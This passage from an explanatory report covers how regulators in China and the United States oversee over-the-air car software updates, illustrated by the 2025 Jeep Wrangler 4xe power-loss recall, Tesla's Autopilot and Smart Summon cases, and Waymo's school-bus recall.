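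More rules may follow, but the details come from AI-generated articles on the web portal Sina and need checking against official texts. *智驾OTA随便更新的乱象，啥时候能彻底管住？* (移动生活舱, 2026) dates a mandatory safety standard for driver assistance to 1 January 2027 and one for automated driving to 1 July 2027, but it gets the date of the 2025 notice wrong. *三新办法2027年施行，以后OTA升级会管得更严吗？* (出行白皮书, 2026) describes a conditional approval route from 2027 for technology that current standards do not cover. According to *四部门征求意见稿划定三方面红线* (AI透视镜, 2026), an October 2026 draft would bar manufacturers from seeking approval for a vehicle before they finish its tests.

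Updates have not become rarer. 汽车商业评论's *智能车的陷阱* (2026) counts 505 releases for passenger cars in the first half of 2026, compared with 258 a year earlier. The 2026 releases contained 5,717 changes to functions, including 1,457 to driver assistance. The update supplier ABUP, which has a commercial interest in the subject, helped produce the count. The earlier half-year also included the new notice and MIIT's meeting, so a temporary slowdown then may have exaggerated the increase. More updates do not necessarily mean worse software, since slightly over half the changes were new functions. The figures show no sign that filing has pushed the industry towards fewer, larger releases.

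### What the regulators learn, and what it costs

By the end of 2024 SAMR had received 4,047 update reports covering 486 million vehicle updates, counting a car again each time it was updated, according to 王楠 (2025), in *两部门发文加强智能网联汽车产品准入和召回管理*. That averages about 800 reports a year since the start of 2020. SAMR's recall figures, from 王楠 for 2024 and 董楠 for 2025, are:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
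| All vehicle recalls | 233 | 190 |
| Vehicles in all recalls | 11.237 million | 6.846 million |
| Recalls by over-the-air update | 19 | 13 |
| Vehicles in recalls by update | 4.068 million | 1.756 million |

Recalls carried out by over-the-air update made up only 7% of recalls in 2025 but 26% of the vehicles recalled, so a single software defect tends to affect many cars. SAMR said its pressure on manufacturers led to 55 of that year's recalls, covering 2.934 million vehicles. Those 55 include recalls for mechanical defects. The figures do not show how often an update filing prompted a recall, or how many of the updates not treated as recalls were repairs that should have been.

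Manufacturers' main worry has been delay. In 2021 Zhang Zhiwen, an analyst at the Gasgoo research institute, told 中国电子报 that the rules required filing and approval but did not specify how long either would take. He said a company that had been updating every two weeks would have to adjust its schedule and perhaps reconsider paid software as a source of income. Gao Chengfei, a consultant whom 董楠 quotes, expects the 2026 quality standard to favour large companies that already have the necessary processes and to raise costs for smaller ones that buy finished software from suppliers without seeing its inner workings. Li Jindi, who runs a certification company, expects companies to spend more on testing and compliance staff at first but lose less to recalls later.

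The regulators argue that their scheme gives companies clear, predictable rules and makes compliance easier. The two departments now share filing information, but manufacturers still have to file with each. The 2024 draft had proposed exploring a single joint filing, which would remove some of the duplicated paperwork while giving the regulators the same information.

The delay matters most for urgent safety repairs. According to MIIT's explanation, these go through the recall procedure, and manufacturers need permission for changed parameters before they restart production. This suggests that a manufacturer can repair cars already on the road before getting that permission, although new cars may have to stay in the factory. A routine update needs only the two filings, so the longest waits should be for new functions, where a few weeks' delay does less harm.

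In return, regulators know about an update before it reaches drivers. If engineers wrongly classify gentler lane-keeping as a minor change, an official can question the decision straight away, whereas an auditor under Regulation 156 might first see it two years later. The official still sees only what the engineers wrote and may not have long to read it, since the 505 releases in the first half of 2026 average about four per working day.

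## The Jeep Wrangler update of October 2025: a faulty release and the response

The United States does not require carmakers to file software updates in advance. In October 2025, its road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), heard about a faulty update from drivers whose cars had lost power. The cars were Jeep Wrangler 4xes, plug-in hybrids made by FCA US, the North American subsidiary of Stellantis. The update changed software in the telematics unit, the car's wireless link. In some cars, this disrupted communication with the hybrid control processor, the central computer of the hybrid system. The processor could then restart while the car was moving and cut power to the wheels.

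### From release to recall

FCA US sent out the update on Friday 10 October, and owners had to accept it through a pop-up message. Stephen Gutowski, an owner quoted in The Stack's *Jeep software update bricks vehicles leaves owners stranded*, clicked yes "without really thinking about it". He could choose when the update ran, but he had no information to help him judge whether it was safe. FCA US alone decided whether it was safe to release, since no outside authority had to approve it.

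The next morning Gutowski read other owners' warnings and tried the car in his parking lot. After about half a mile it lost power, prompted him to shift into park and would not go back into drive. Another owner, quoted in Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* (2025), lost power at 70 mph on an interstate, restarted on the shoulder and drove about five miles before losing power again. MoparInsiders' *Jeep® Wrangler 4xe Over-The-Air (OTA) Update Leaves Owners Stranded* reports that several cars ran normally for a while after installation. Automatically returning to a backup copy would not have helped, because the new software seems to have started properly and the problem seems to have occurred later, in a different unit.

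FCA US cancelled the update on Friday evening. On Saturday its support team, Jeep Cares, said on an owners' forum that it could not remove copies that cars had already downloaded. It asked owners who saw the pop-up to keep deferring it, and those who had installed the update to take extreme care and avoid the hybrid and electric driving modes. After 6 p.m. Eastern time that day, the company sent out a fix without a pop-up. To receive it, a car had to be switched on for at least ten minutes in good cellular coverage. Gutowski's car got the fix on Sunday morning and drove normally afterwards, but Jalopnik found other owners who still had problems. Hurd (2025) reports in *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Owners Still Waiting for Answers* that some cars were still at dealers a week after the release.

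The formal process began on Tuesday 14 October. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which FCA US wrote, gives the sequence:

- **14 October:** The company's safety compliance office opened an investigation. NHTSA telephoned to say it had received more than 200 complaints and had noticed discussion online, and Transport Canada emailed about seven complaints of its own. The compliance office met the engineers to work out what was failing and in which cars.
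- **16 October:** A company committee decided that the cars had a safety defect, which US law requires manufacturers to report.
- **17 October:** FCA US filed the report.

A recall within a week of release is fast, and Hurd suggested it might be a record. But Jeep Cares had been warning drivers since Saturday, and the fix was already going out to cars when the compliance office opened its investigation three days later. The report does not explain the gap or state whether the office acted before or after the regulators made contact.

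The official report also leaves out the release date, the cancellation and the date of the fix, and the space for the cause of the defect is blank. WardsAuto and other outlets supplied the missing dates, largely from Jeep Cares posts on the forum. The official report shows when the company investigated, but not how long the faulty software had been available to drivers.

### What the figures count

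| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 24,238 | US cars that FCA US connected to the update through its records |
| About 1,707 | Additional cars recalled in Canada |
| More than 200 | Owners' complaints that NHTSA had received by 14 October |
| 7 | Complaints that Transport Canada had received by then |
| 111 | FCA US's customer assistance records |
| 69 | Field reports, such as those from dealers and company staff |
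| 55 | Other service records |
| 0 | Warranty claims |

FCA US estimated that 100% of the 24,238 cars had the defect, meaning that each could lose power, though not all did. That estimate may be slightly too high, because the company's public statement, reprinted in The Autopian's *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wranglers After Bricking Them With An OTA Update*, describes cars that "may have received and installed" the update.

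These figures don't show how many cars lost power. Some drivers may have been counted more than once because they complained to NHTSA, phoned Jeep and also appeared in a dealer's report, and others may have restarted the car and told no one. FCA US's own records came from all markets and arrived between 10 and 14 October.

There were no warranty claims, even though tow trucks had been delivering Wranglers to dealers all weekend. Dealers normally submit claims to get paid for repairs, and in the first days they had no repair to perform. A manufacturer that watched only its warranty data would therefore have missed the problem.

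FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries as of 15 October. This is weak evidence that the fault was mild, because drivers were losing power on motorways.

### How a telematics fault reached the wheels

A telematics unit plays no part in moving the car, but a fault in this one could stop it because the unit's connection to the hybrid control processor gave the fault a path to the drive system. The Autopian explains that the connection supports starting the car from a phone app, navigation that takes account of the remaining electric range, and reports on the vehicle's health.

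In its report, FCA US described "incomplete communication" between the two units, which could make the processor reset. It did not state what was missing from the communication or why the processor restarted instead of continuing to run. MoparInsiders attributes the failure to an incomplete version of the telematics software. These explanations call for different precautions. A check of the finished package might have caught missing pieces, but if the package was complete and its software communicated badly, only a test of the two units together would have shown the fault.

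To find the fault before release, engineers needed to drive a 4xe with both the telematics module and the hybrid control processor running, and for long enough, since some cars failed only after a period of normal driving. The new telematics software could have passed every bench test of whether it connected to the mobile network, downloaded files and reported the car's position. *Global Telematics Box Module (TBM) Firmware Over The Air (FOTA) Update* (2025), an FCA US bulletin on an earlier telematics update, covers Wranglers and Gladiator pickups in general, but a drive in a petrol Wrangler might also have missed the fault because petrol models have no hybrid control processor.

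They could also have tested whether the car kept its drive power when messages to the processor were late, cut short or missing. This second test would be more valuable in the long run, because it would protect the car against telematics faults nobody has thought of yet.

In September 2025, the month before the Wrangler update, FCA US recalled nearly 92,000 plug-in hybrid Jeep Grand Cherokees in the United States for a software error that could cut drive power, according to WardsAuto. BNN Bloomberg's *More than 3,000 Jeep vehicles subject to recall in Canada* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the hybrid control processor could misinterpret a signal from the battery pack's control module. The signal came from a different module than in the Wrangler failure, but the result was again a loss of propulsion without warning. The two models may not share the same software, so the earlier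 recall is only suggestive, but it makes it harder to treat the Wrangler failure as purely a telematics problem.

A manufacturer can face this problem even when it has changed nothing itself. The Autopian reports that a 2025 update by the satellite radio company SiriusXM made the infotainment systems in certain Audis restart repeatedly, and that the restarts stopped completely only after Audi updated the cars' own software. It also mentions Rivian owners who reported in 2023 that over-the-air updates had left their vehicles inoperable.

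### What stopped the failures

FCA US told NHTSA that it had prevented further loss of power with "an update to the backend policy", and that the final remedy was still under development. The report does not define "backend policy". A backend is normally the manufacturer's servers, and a policy there can control what a connected car does without necessarily replacing any of its software.

Press accounts describe a rollback instead. Drawing on an internal message to dealers posted on social media, Bell (2025) wrote in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* that Saturday's fix restored the previous version. Hurd at first wrote that it "reportedly" did so. A week later, in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (2025), he stated without qualification that rolling back the update fixed the problem. FCA US's report to the regulator does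 not mention a return to an earlier version.

Both accounts could be true if the new policy made each car reinstall its old telematics software. Alternatively, the policy may have switched off whatever was disturbing the processor and left the new software in place. The instructions to owners fit both possibilities, since a car would need power and a signal to receive either a new setting or the old software.

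The difference between rolling back the software and suppressing the fault matters for a car in an underground garage, or one whose settings somebody later changes. After a rollback, the faulty software is no longer running and the car is as safe as it was on Thursday. If the policy only suppressed the fault, the car is safe only while the policy is installed and applied. The regulator's public documents do not show which happened, so "containment" is a more cautious term for Saturday's fix than "rollback".

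Containment also did not count as a remedy. In NHTSA's *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025), a letter dated 22 October, the agency marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report. It also reminded FCA US that it would have to file eight quarterly reports on the recall, then three annual ones. The next day dealers received FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), which stopped sales of the affected cars and warned of a civil penalty of up to $27,874 for each one delivered without the recall repair. Owners could therefore keep driving Wranglers that had received Saturday's fix, but dealers could not sell affected Wranglers that had received the same fix.

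FCA US's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, warned of a possible crash, said no remedy was available yet and invited owners to sign up for news of "remedy parts". It did not mention the interim fix, so owners could not learn from it whether their cars had already received any protection.

FCA US had originally planned to notify owners of the remedy on 25 and 26 November. The letters it mailed on 20 November were interim. *Jeep Wrangler 4xe recalled over injury risk*, on itsrecalled.pages.dev, carries a copy of NHTSA's summary that records this mailing and still lists the remedy as under development. The permanent remedy and the date it reached the cars have therefore not been established.

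### What a staged rollout could have caught

A staged rollout was well suited to catching this fault. The fault appeared within hours in some cars, it was dramatic, and cars without the update kept working, which pointed to the cause. Hurd also notes that the update did not fix anything critical, so delaying it for most owners by a week would have done very little harm.

FCA US may have released the update in stages. Its May 2025 bulletin describes telematics updates as a "phased roll-out", and a bulletin for the 2026 Grand Cherokee, *Global Telematics Box Module (TBM) Firmware Over The Air (FOTA) Update* (2026), concerns the same kind of update. Neither bulletin covers the October release, and the recall documents do not describe its pace. If it did use stages, they did not keep the problem small, since nearly 26,000 cars in two countries were still recalled even though the company cancelled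 the update on the day it came out.

A small first group would not have been enough without good monitoring. By the fourth day, after a weekend of publicity, NHTSA had about one complaint for every 120 recalled US cars. At that rate, a first group of 1%, or 242 cars, would have produced two complaints, which an official or engineer could easily have taken for unrelated breakdowns. A group of 10% would have produced about 20, which would have been much harder to overlook, but it would also have exposed some 2,400 households to the fault.

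Automatic reports would work better than complaints. If each car counted unexpected restarts of its hybrid control processor and sent the total to the manufacturer, the manufacturer could notice a jump among a few hundred updated cars within a day. However, these reports would travel through the telematics unit, the component that the update had changed. In this case the unit could still receive Saturday's fix, so it could probably have sent reports too. For other faults, the manufacturer should treat a lack of reports from an updated car as a warning.

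Someone also has to be available to read the reports. Jalopnik's writer, who used to work in the software industry, criticised the decision to release the update late on a Friday, when dealers and engineers were leaving for the weekend. The Stack compared the incident to the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled more than eight million Windows computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike afterwards promised to release updates in stages, beginning with a small "canary" group.

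### Finding the affected cars

After FCA US learned of the fault, it used its update records to identify the cars in the faulty release, and had a figure for the regulator within three days of opening its investigation. The recalled cars left the factory between 21 February 2023 and 5 June 2025, so a recall based on production dates alone would have included every plug-in Wrangler from those 27 months.

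Owners had to wait longer for the same information, because they could not look up their cars on NHTSA's website until 23 October, thirteen days after the release. Jeep Cares cautioned, as Hurd reported, that the version number on the car's own screen would not help. That number belonged to the infotainment software, which the update had not changed, so a Wrangler with the faulty telematics software displayed the same number as one without it.

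## Tesla's Autopilot recall: updates inside and outside the recall system

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla used a software update to repair this defect, whereas the Jeep update had created one. Almost all the cars received the new software, but NHTSA then questioned whether it worked and why Tesla had released related safety changes outside the recall.

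### When a remote fix counts as a recall

Under US self-certification, no authority approves a vehicle or its later software updates in advance. Tesla, for example, certified its own Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, and put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA began examining the process and technical data behind that certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

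A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must file a recall notice within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about the defect. It must also notify owners and provide a free remedy.

Remote updates let manufacturers repair cars without any of these steps. In late September 2021, Tesla sent some cars an update that helped Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. NHTSA was already investigating crashes in which Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. In a letter of 12 October, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice for any over-the-air update that mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk. It asked which incidents had prompted the update, whether the new software would have changed the outcome of those crashes, and whether Tesla would file a recall. If Tesla declined, it had to give its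 technical or legal reasons. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought NHTSA clearly wanted a recall, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*.

NHTSA's position is sensible, since a dangerous fault is just as dangerous when its repair is delivered wirelessly. But it leaves room for argument, because an update can make a car safer even if the old version was not defective. A manufacturer must report a recall if it repairs an unreasonably dangerous camera program, but not if it improves an acceptable one. As under Regulation 156, the manufacturer first decides which case applies, and NHTSA can investigate if it disagrees. If NHTSA finds a defect and the manufacturer still does not issue a recall, a panel considers whether to force one (E&E News, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving'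 mode*).

A remote repair can also come long before the recall. In 2023 some Teslas had a fault that could overstress parts on a circuit board and make the steering wheel hard to turn. Tesla began sending out a fix on 19 October 2023, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-092* (2025). It did not report a recall until early 2025, when 99% of the affected US cars already had the new software. NHTSA had meanwhile been investigating steering complaints, but Tesla said its recall was not a response to that investigation, according to TFLcar's *Nearly 378,000 Teslas Recalled to Address Loss of Power Steering Assist* (2025). Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation in June 2026.

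Most drivers were better off getting the repair early than waiting for the recall paperwork. The delay mattered more for the remaining 1% of cars, nearly 4,000, because their owners had no recall notice urging them to update. These dates alone do not show that Tesla broke the five-day rule, which depends on when the company knew or should have known that the fault was a safety defect.

### A defect in how the car supervised its driver

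Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021 because of 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles, and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 of them because, for example, the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the other 467 followed three patterns:

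- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

The 467 crashes caused 14 deaths and 54 injuries. NHTSA found that all the deaths occurred in the frontal crashes.

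The agency concluded that drivers trusted Autopilot too much because it did so much of the driving and was so easy to switch on, and that its checks on their attention were weak. This defect differed from the Jeep fault because Autopilot could work as Tesla had designed it and still leave a driver inattentive. Finding out whether a repair worked would require measuring how drivers behaved with the new software.

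NHTSA discussed its tentative conclusions and Tesla's proposed update with the company between 16 October and 4 December 2023. The regulator therefore knew about the change in advance, but Tesla did not need NHTSA's permission to release the update.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla emphasised that the driver operates the car and is responsible for keeping both hands on the wheel and watching the road. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but accepted the legal duties of a recall, which it described as voluntary and intended to resolve the investigation.

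### Five changes, delivered to almost every car

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter the agency sent to Tesla the following May, sets out the remedy in five parts.

| Problem | What Tesla changed |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that Autosteer has switched off | Added an optional setting to start Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, so the car slows more noticeably |
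| Drivers can use Autopilot off the motorway | Made attention checks stricter as the car approaches traffic controls, such as lights |
| Drivers may stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Increased monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers may disengage from the task of driving | Introduced a one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
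| Warnings are easy to miss | Enlarged the text and moved it higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

Tesla began installing the software in new cars on 7 December and planned to start sending it to existing ones on or shortly after 12 December. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 cars (90%) by its first report in May 2024 and 2,007,492 (98.8%) by January 2026. Tesla listed no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe for two million cars dating back to 2012, so some of the unremedied 1.2% may no longer be on American roads.

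Other remote recalls have reached similar completion rates. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) lists 99.9% for the power-steering recall, and its *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) lists 99.3% for the recall of Tesla software that could fail to detect an unlatched bonnet.

Recalls that require physical repairs can leave many more cars unrepaired. A Honda recall for seat belts that might be missing a rivet was about 84% complete in late 2024, according to NHTSA's *Front Seat Belt Assemblies may be Missing the Rivet* (2025). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026) shows that Tesla had replaced or checked air bags in only 365 of 487 recalled cars, or 75%, by July 2026, 17 months after it began notifying owners. Two recalls, one of them very small, do not establish an average. But the difference makes sense, because an owner can install an update while the car is parked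 at home, whereas an air bag repair requires an appointment.

These percentages measure delivery. A car with the Autopilot software counts as remedied whether or not its driver pays any more attention.

### NHTSA's doubts about the remedy

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation and opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) and the letter to Tesla describe four concerns.

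The agency had identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened in slippery conditions and five followed an accidental steering override, so all three earlier patterns had continued.

NHTSA had also tested cars at its research centre. With the cabin camera covered, it could not identify a difference between the old and new software in when the sequence of driver warnings began. This finding concerns one aspect of the warnings under one condition, so it does not show that the whole remedy failed. But the condition matters because a driver who wants to avoid monitoring has an obvious reason to cover the camera.

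Another worry was whether the remedy would last. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update after sale. Drivers had to turn it on in a menu, and could switch it off again, even while driving. A driver who never opened the menu got no benefit from this part of the remedy, though there may be a case for keeping familiar controls, since changing them without warning could confuse people. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity and timing of the extra monitoring after Autopilot starts. A car could therefore still count as "remedied" in the recall figures after a later update had changed the remedy.

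Tesla had also released two related updates outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, in which tyres lose their grip on a film of water. The other addressed high-speed collisions in lanes where traffic must turn. NHTSA had raised these conditions with Tesla before the recall and wanted to know why the updates were not part of it. Tesla needed to file a recall for these updates only if they repaired a safety defect, not if they were ordinary improvements.

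Koopman saw the recall as an attempt to pacify NHTSA. He accused Tesla of trying "to do the least possible remedy" and warned that other manufacturers would do the same unless the agency responded forcefully (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*). The optional setting and the test with the covered camera support his criticism of the remedy, but they are weaker evidence about Tesla's motives.

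Missy Cummings, who studies automated vehicles at George Mason University, told Krisher that a driver can keep looking at the road while thinking about something else, and that no monitoring technology can force a person to pay attention. If she is right, even well-designed warnings would leave some of the risk. Safety experts told Krisher that NHTSA could instead seek limits on where Autopilot works, or make Tesla disable it until it was fixed. In its recall report, Tesla describes Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways, except when it works with a separate feature for city streets. The remedy made the checks stricter off those highways but did not stop drivers from using Autopilot there.

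### What the 20 crashes can show

The crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate any of the three patterns. Without the distance driven, the crash count cannot establish whether the remedy reduced them or by how much.

NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of miles driven each week on Autopilot by cars with and without the remedy, a software update, which are needed to compare the two groups' crash rates. Suppose that updated cars had 20 crashes in 400 million miles on Autopilot, while the others had 20 in 200 million. The updated cars would have crashed half as often per mile, which would suggest that the remedy helped. If both groups had driven 200 million miles, their crash rates would be the same and would not suggest a benefit.

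The earlier total of 467 crashes is not a useful baseline. Those crashes accumulated over a longer period, and NHTSA counted them after a detailed review, whereas its analysis of the 20 later crashes was preliminary. Even comparing crashes per mile could mislead, because drivers who install updates quickly may differ from those who delay, and the first months after release were in winter, when slippery roads are more common.

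The five crashes after accidental steering overrides are especially hard to interpret because some or all of the drivers may never have switched on the one-pull setting, the part of the remedy aimed at this problem. If they hadn't, their crashes are evidence against making the setting optional, but can't show whether it works when used. NHTSA asked for the number of cars with the setting on and off each week.

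The count could also be too low. It came mainly from reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order after certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. NHTSA has since investigated Tesla for filing such reports late, according to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems*.

RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an independent listing of the agency's cases, showed the recall query still open in April 2026, after two years, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since. The software changes every few weeks or months, so by the time the agency decides whether the December 2023 remedy was adequate, few cars may still be running it in its original form. NHTSA has meanwhile opened a similar query into whether a software recall of Waymo's driverless cars worked.

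### What the regulator had to ask for afterwards

NHTSA sent Tesla 17 questions in May 2024, some with dozens of parts. They give a good idea of what a regulator lacks when nobody has to file updates in advance. For each vehicle in the investigation, it wanted:

- the software, firmware and hardware versions installed originally, and the most recent updates
- the date Tesla sent the recall software and the date the car installed it
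- the number and dates of Autopilot warnings that counted towards a suspension, and of the suspensions themselves

For every crash, Tesla had to state which firmware the car was running and whether the remedy was installed. NHTSA needed this information to distinguish failures of the new software from crashes in cars that had not yet received it.

The agency also asked for a history of changes since July 2023 that might affect driver attention or how Autopilot detected and responded to objects. For each one, Tesla had to give the software version before and after, the reason for the change and how it was delivered to the cars. For each related update outside the recall, NHTSA asked how Tesla had found the problem, how many crashes it expected the update to prevent, how many the update had prevented, and why Tesla had not filed a recall. Under China's rules, regulators would have received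 each update's purpose and impact assessment before release.

NHTSA asked Tesla about changes it might make in the next 120 days, so an open investigation can give the agency some warning of future updates.

In 2024, a company that failed to respond fully to an NHTSA information request could face penalties of up to $27,168 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $136 million for a related series of violations. Tesla's first response arrived on the due date, 1 July. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of it, so no public version was available. Tesla later received an extension to 4 September for attachments about the updates it had left out of the recall. NHTSA (2024) recorded the reason as technical difficulties.

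The regulator could therefore learn much more than the public. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the answers could include trade secrets and details about individual drivers. But without even a redacted version, outside researchers cannot assess Tesla's explanation for the separate updates. Redactions also limit what people can learn about individual crashes, a problem that *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises about federal crash records. FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system.

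NHTSA had to gather similar information again in 2026, when it investigated FSD crashes in which poor visibility impaired the cameras. Tesla had updated the system that detects such conditions. NHTSA (2026) planned to find out how widely Tesla had deployed the update, which cars could accept it and how well it worked.

### Smart Summon: six updates and no recall

NHTSA took a different course with Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner move a car across a car park using a phone app. It opened an investigation on 6 January 2025, after a complaint and press reports of cars hitting posts or parked vehicles. NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) notes that Tesla had reported none of the feature's crashes under the Standing General Order. That order covers publicly accessible roads, while Summon is intended for car parks and private property, so it is unclear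 how many of the crashes Tesla had to report.

Tesla changed the software while the investigation was under way:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Two updates to detect blocked cameras |
| 20 and 30 January | Two further updates, because snow or condensation could still block a camera without the car noticing |
| 6 February | An update to improve the response to moving gates |
| 20 November | An update to improve object detection |

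The first two updates came a day before NHTSA sent its questions on 16 January (*Information Request ID PE24033-01*, 2025). Tesla could respond to problems within days, but NHTSA was investigating a feature that kept changing. The rapid updates in January suggest that the first attempt to detect blocked cameras was incomplete.

NHTSA closed its investigation of Actually Smart Summon on 3 April 2026 without a recall. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, among millions of uses. Nobody was hurt, and almost all the crashes caused only minor damage. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had judged Tesla's six updates adequate. NHTSA itself said only that it closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, and that the closure was not a finding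 that no safety defect existed. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that Tesla did not immediately comment.

The agency applied similar reasoning in July 2026 when it closed a four-year investigation into 695,000 Teslas that could slow down unexpectedly. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency did so because of the low demonstrated hazard to drivers.

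Treating Autopilot and Summon separately is defensible because crashes linked to Autopilot had killed 14 people, whereas cars using Summon had mostly scraped parked cars and gates. Requiring a recall for every small correction would also produce so many notices that owners might ignore the important ones.

However, an update issued outside the recall system lacks several safeguards. The manufacturer does not have to send owners recall letters or give NHTSA quarterly completion figures, and the agency cannot open a recall query into a repair that was never part of a recall. NHTSA partly made up for this in its Summon investigation by establishing that owners of the affected cars had received all six updates and by placing detailed descriptions of the updates in a public file.

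No such file exists for a repair the regulator doesn't know about. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition about engine failures in certain Ford vans and trucks. The petitioner alleges that Ford knew the cause and released a software patch that raised the engine's idling speed, without announcing a recall or notifying owners. NHTSA has not decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is correct, the agency learned of a safety repair from a member of the public after Ford had released it.

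## Waymo's school bus recall: a software fix whose effect is in doubt

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owns every car that runs its driving software, so it doesn't have to persuade customers to accept an update, and it knows which version each car has. After its taxis began driving past stopped school buses in autumn 2025, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars in less than two weeks. A year later NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had found happened after the update.

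### An update that introduced the fault

In Texas, for example, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped. The Waymo cars slowed or stopped, then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, traces this behaviour to an earlier software update, dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars already had features that kept them from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. The August update changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way.

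A reviewer who looked only at the changes could easily have missed this, because the features that set the car moving predated the update. Prediction software in driverless cars generally relies on models trained on driving data, although the filing does not describe Waymo's method. Nobody can tell from such a model's weights how it will treat a school bus. Testers had to put a car with the new predictions in front of a stopped bus and see whether it waited.

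Waymo did not deploy the release broadly until mid-September, and the first event it knows of happened on 22 September. Any cars that had the software earlier gave no useful warning. A staged rollout can reveal a fault early only if the first cars encounter the situation that triggers it, and most taxi trips do not include a stopped school bus.

Returning to the previous release should have removed the fault, but it would also have undone every other change in the August release. Waymo wrote a correction instead, and did not say in its filing whether it had considered a rollback.

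### Why the recall came last

The dates come from Waymo's filing, the notice that opened NHTSA's first investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), and the agency's later questions (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

- **22 September 2025:** A Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. On the same date a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a bus, close to students who were getting off.
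- **17 October:** NHTSA opened an investigation because of a media report about the Atlanta incident.
- **30 October:** Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release.
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installed the correction in stages on all affected cars.
- **2 December:** Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall.
- **3 December:** NHTSA sent Waymo its questions.
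- **10 December:** Waymo filed recall 25E084.
- **6 November 2026:** NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars.

As with Tesla's power-steering repair, fixing the cars before filing the recall report was safer than waiting. But by the time NHTSA received the report, little remained to be done, since Waymo had no owners to notify and no unrepaired cars. Although NHTSA's investigation was already open, the agency had no formal opportunity to question the remedy before Waymo deployed it.

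The report arrived 23 days after Waymo finished installing the new software, so the company could have described how the updated cars were behaving around school buses. Waymo reported only that it had installed the fix after "successful validation", without describing the tests or giving their results.

Before deciding on the recall, the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. This suggests the company was still weighing whether the behaviour was a safety defect a month after deciding to correct it. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, asks why Waymo does not treat such corrections as recalls from the start, and whether it at least reports them to NHTSA. Filing the recall did allow NHTSA to open a recall query a year later.

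A year later, Waymo also updated its software before filing a recall. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), on 6 November 2026 the company finished an update to how its cars respond to police directing traffic, and it filed the recall on 19 November.

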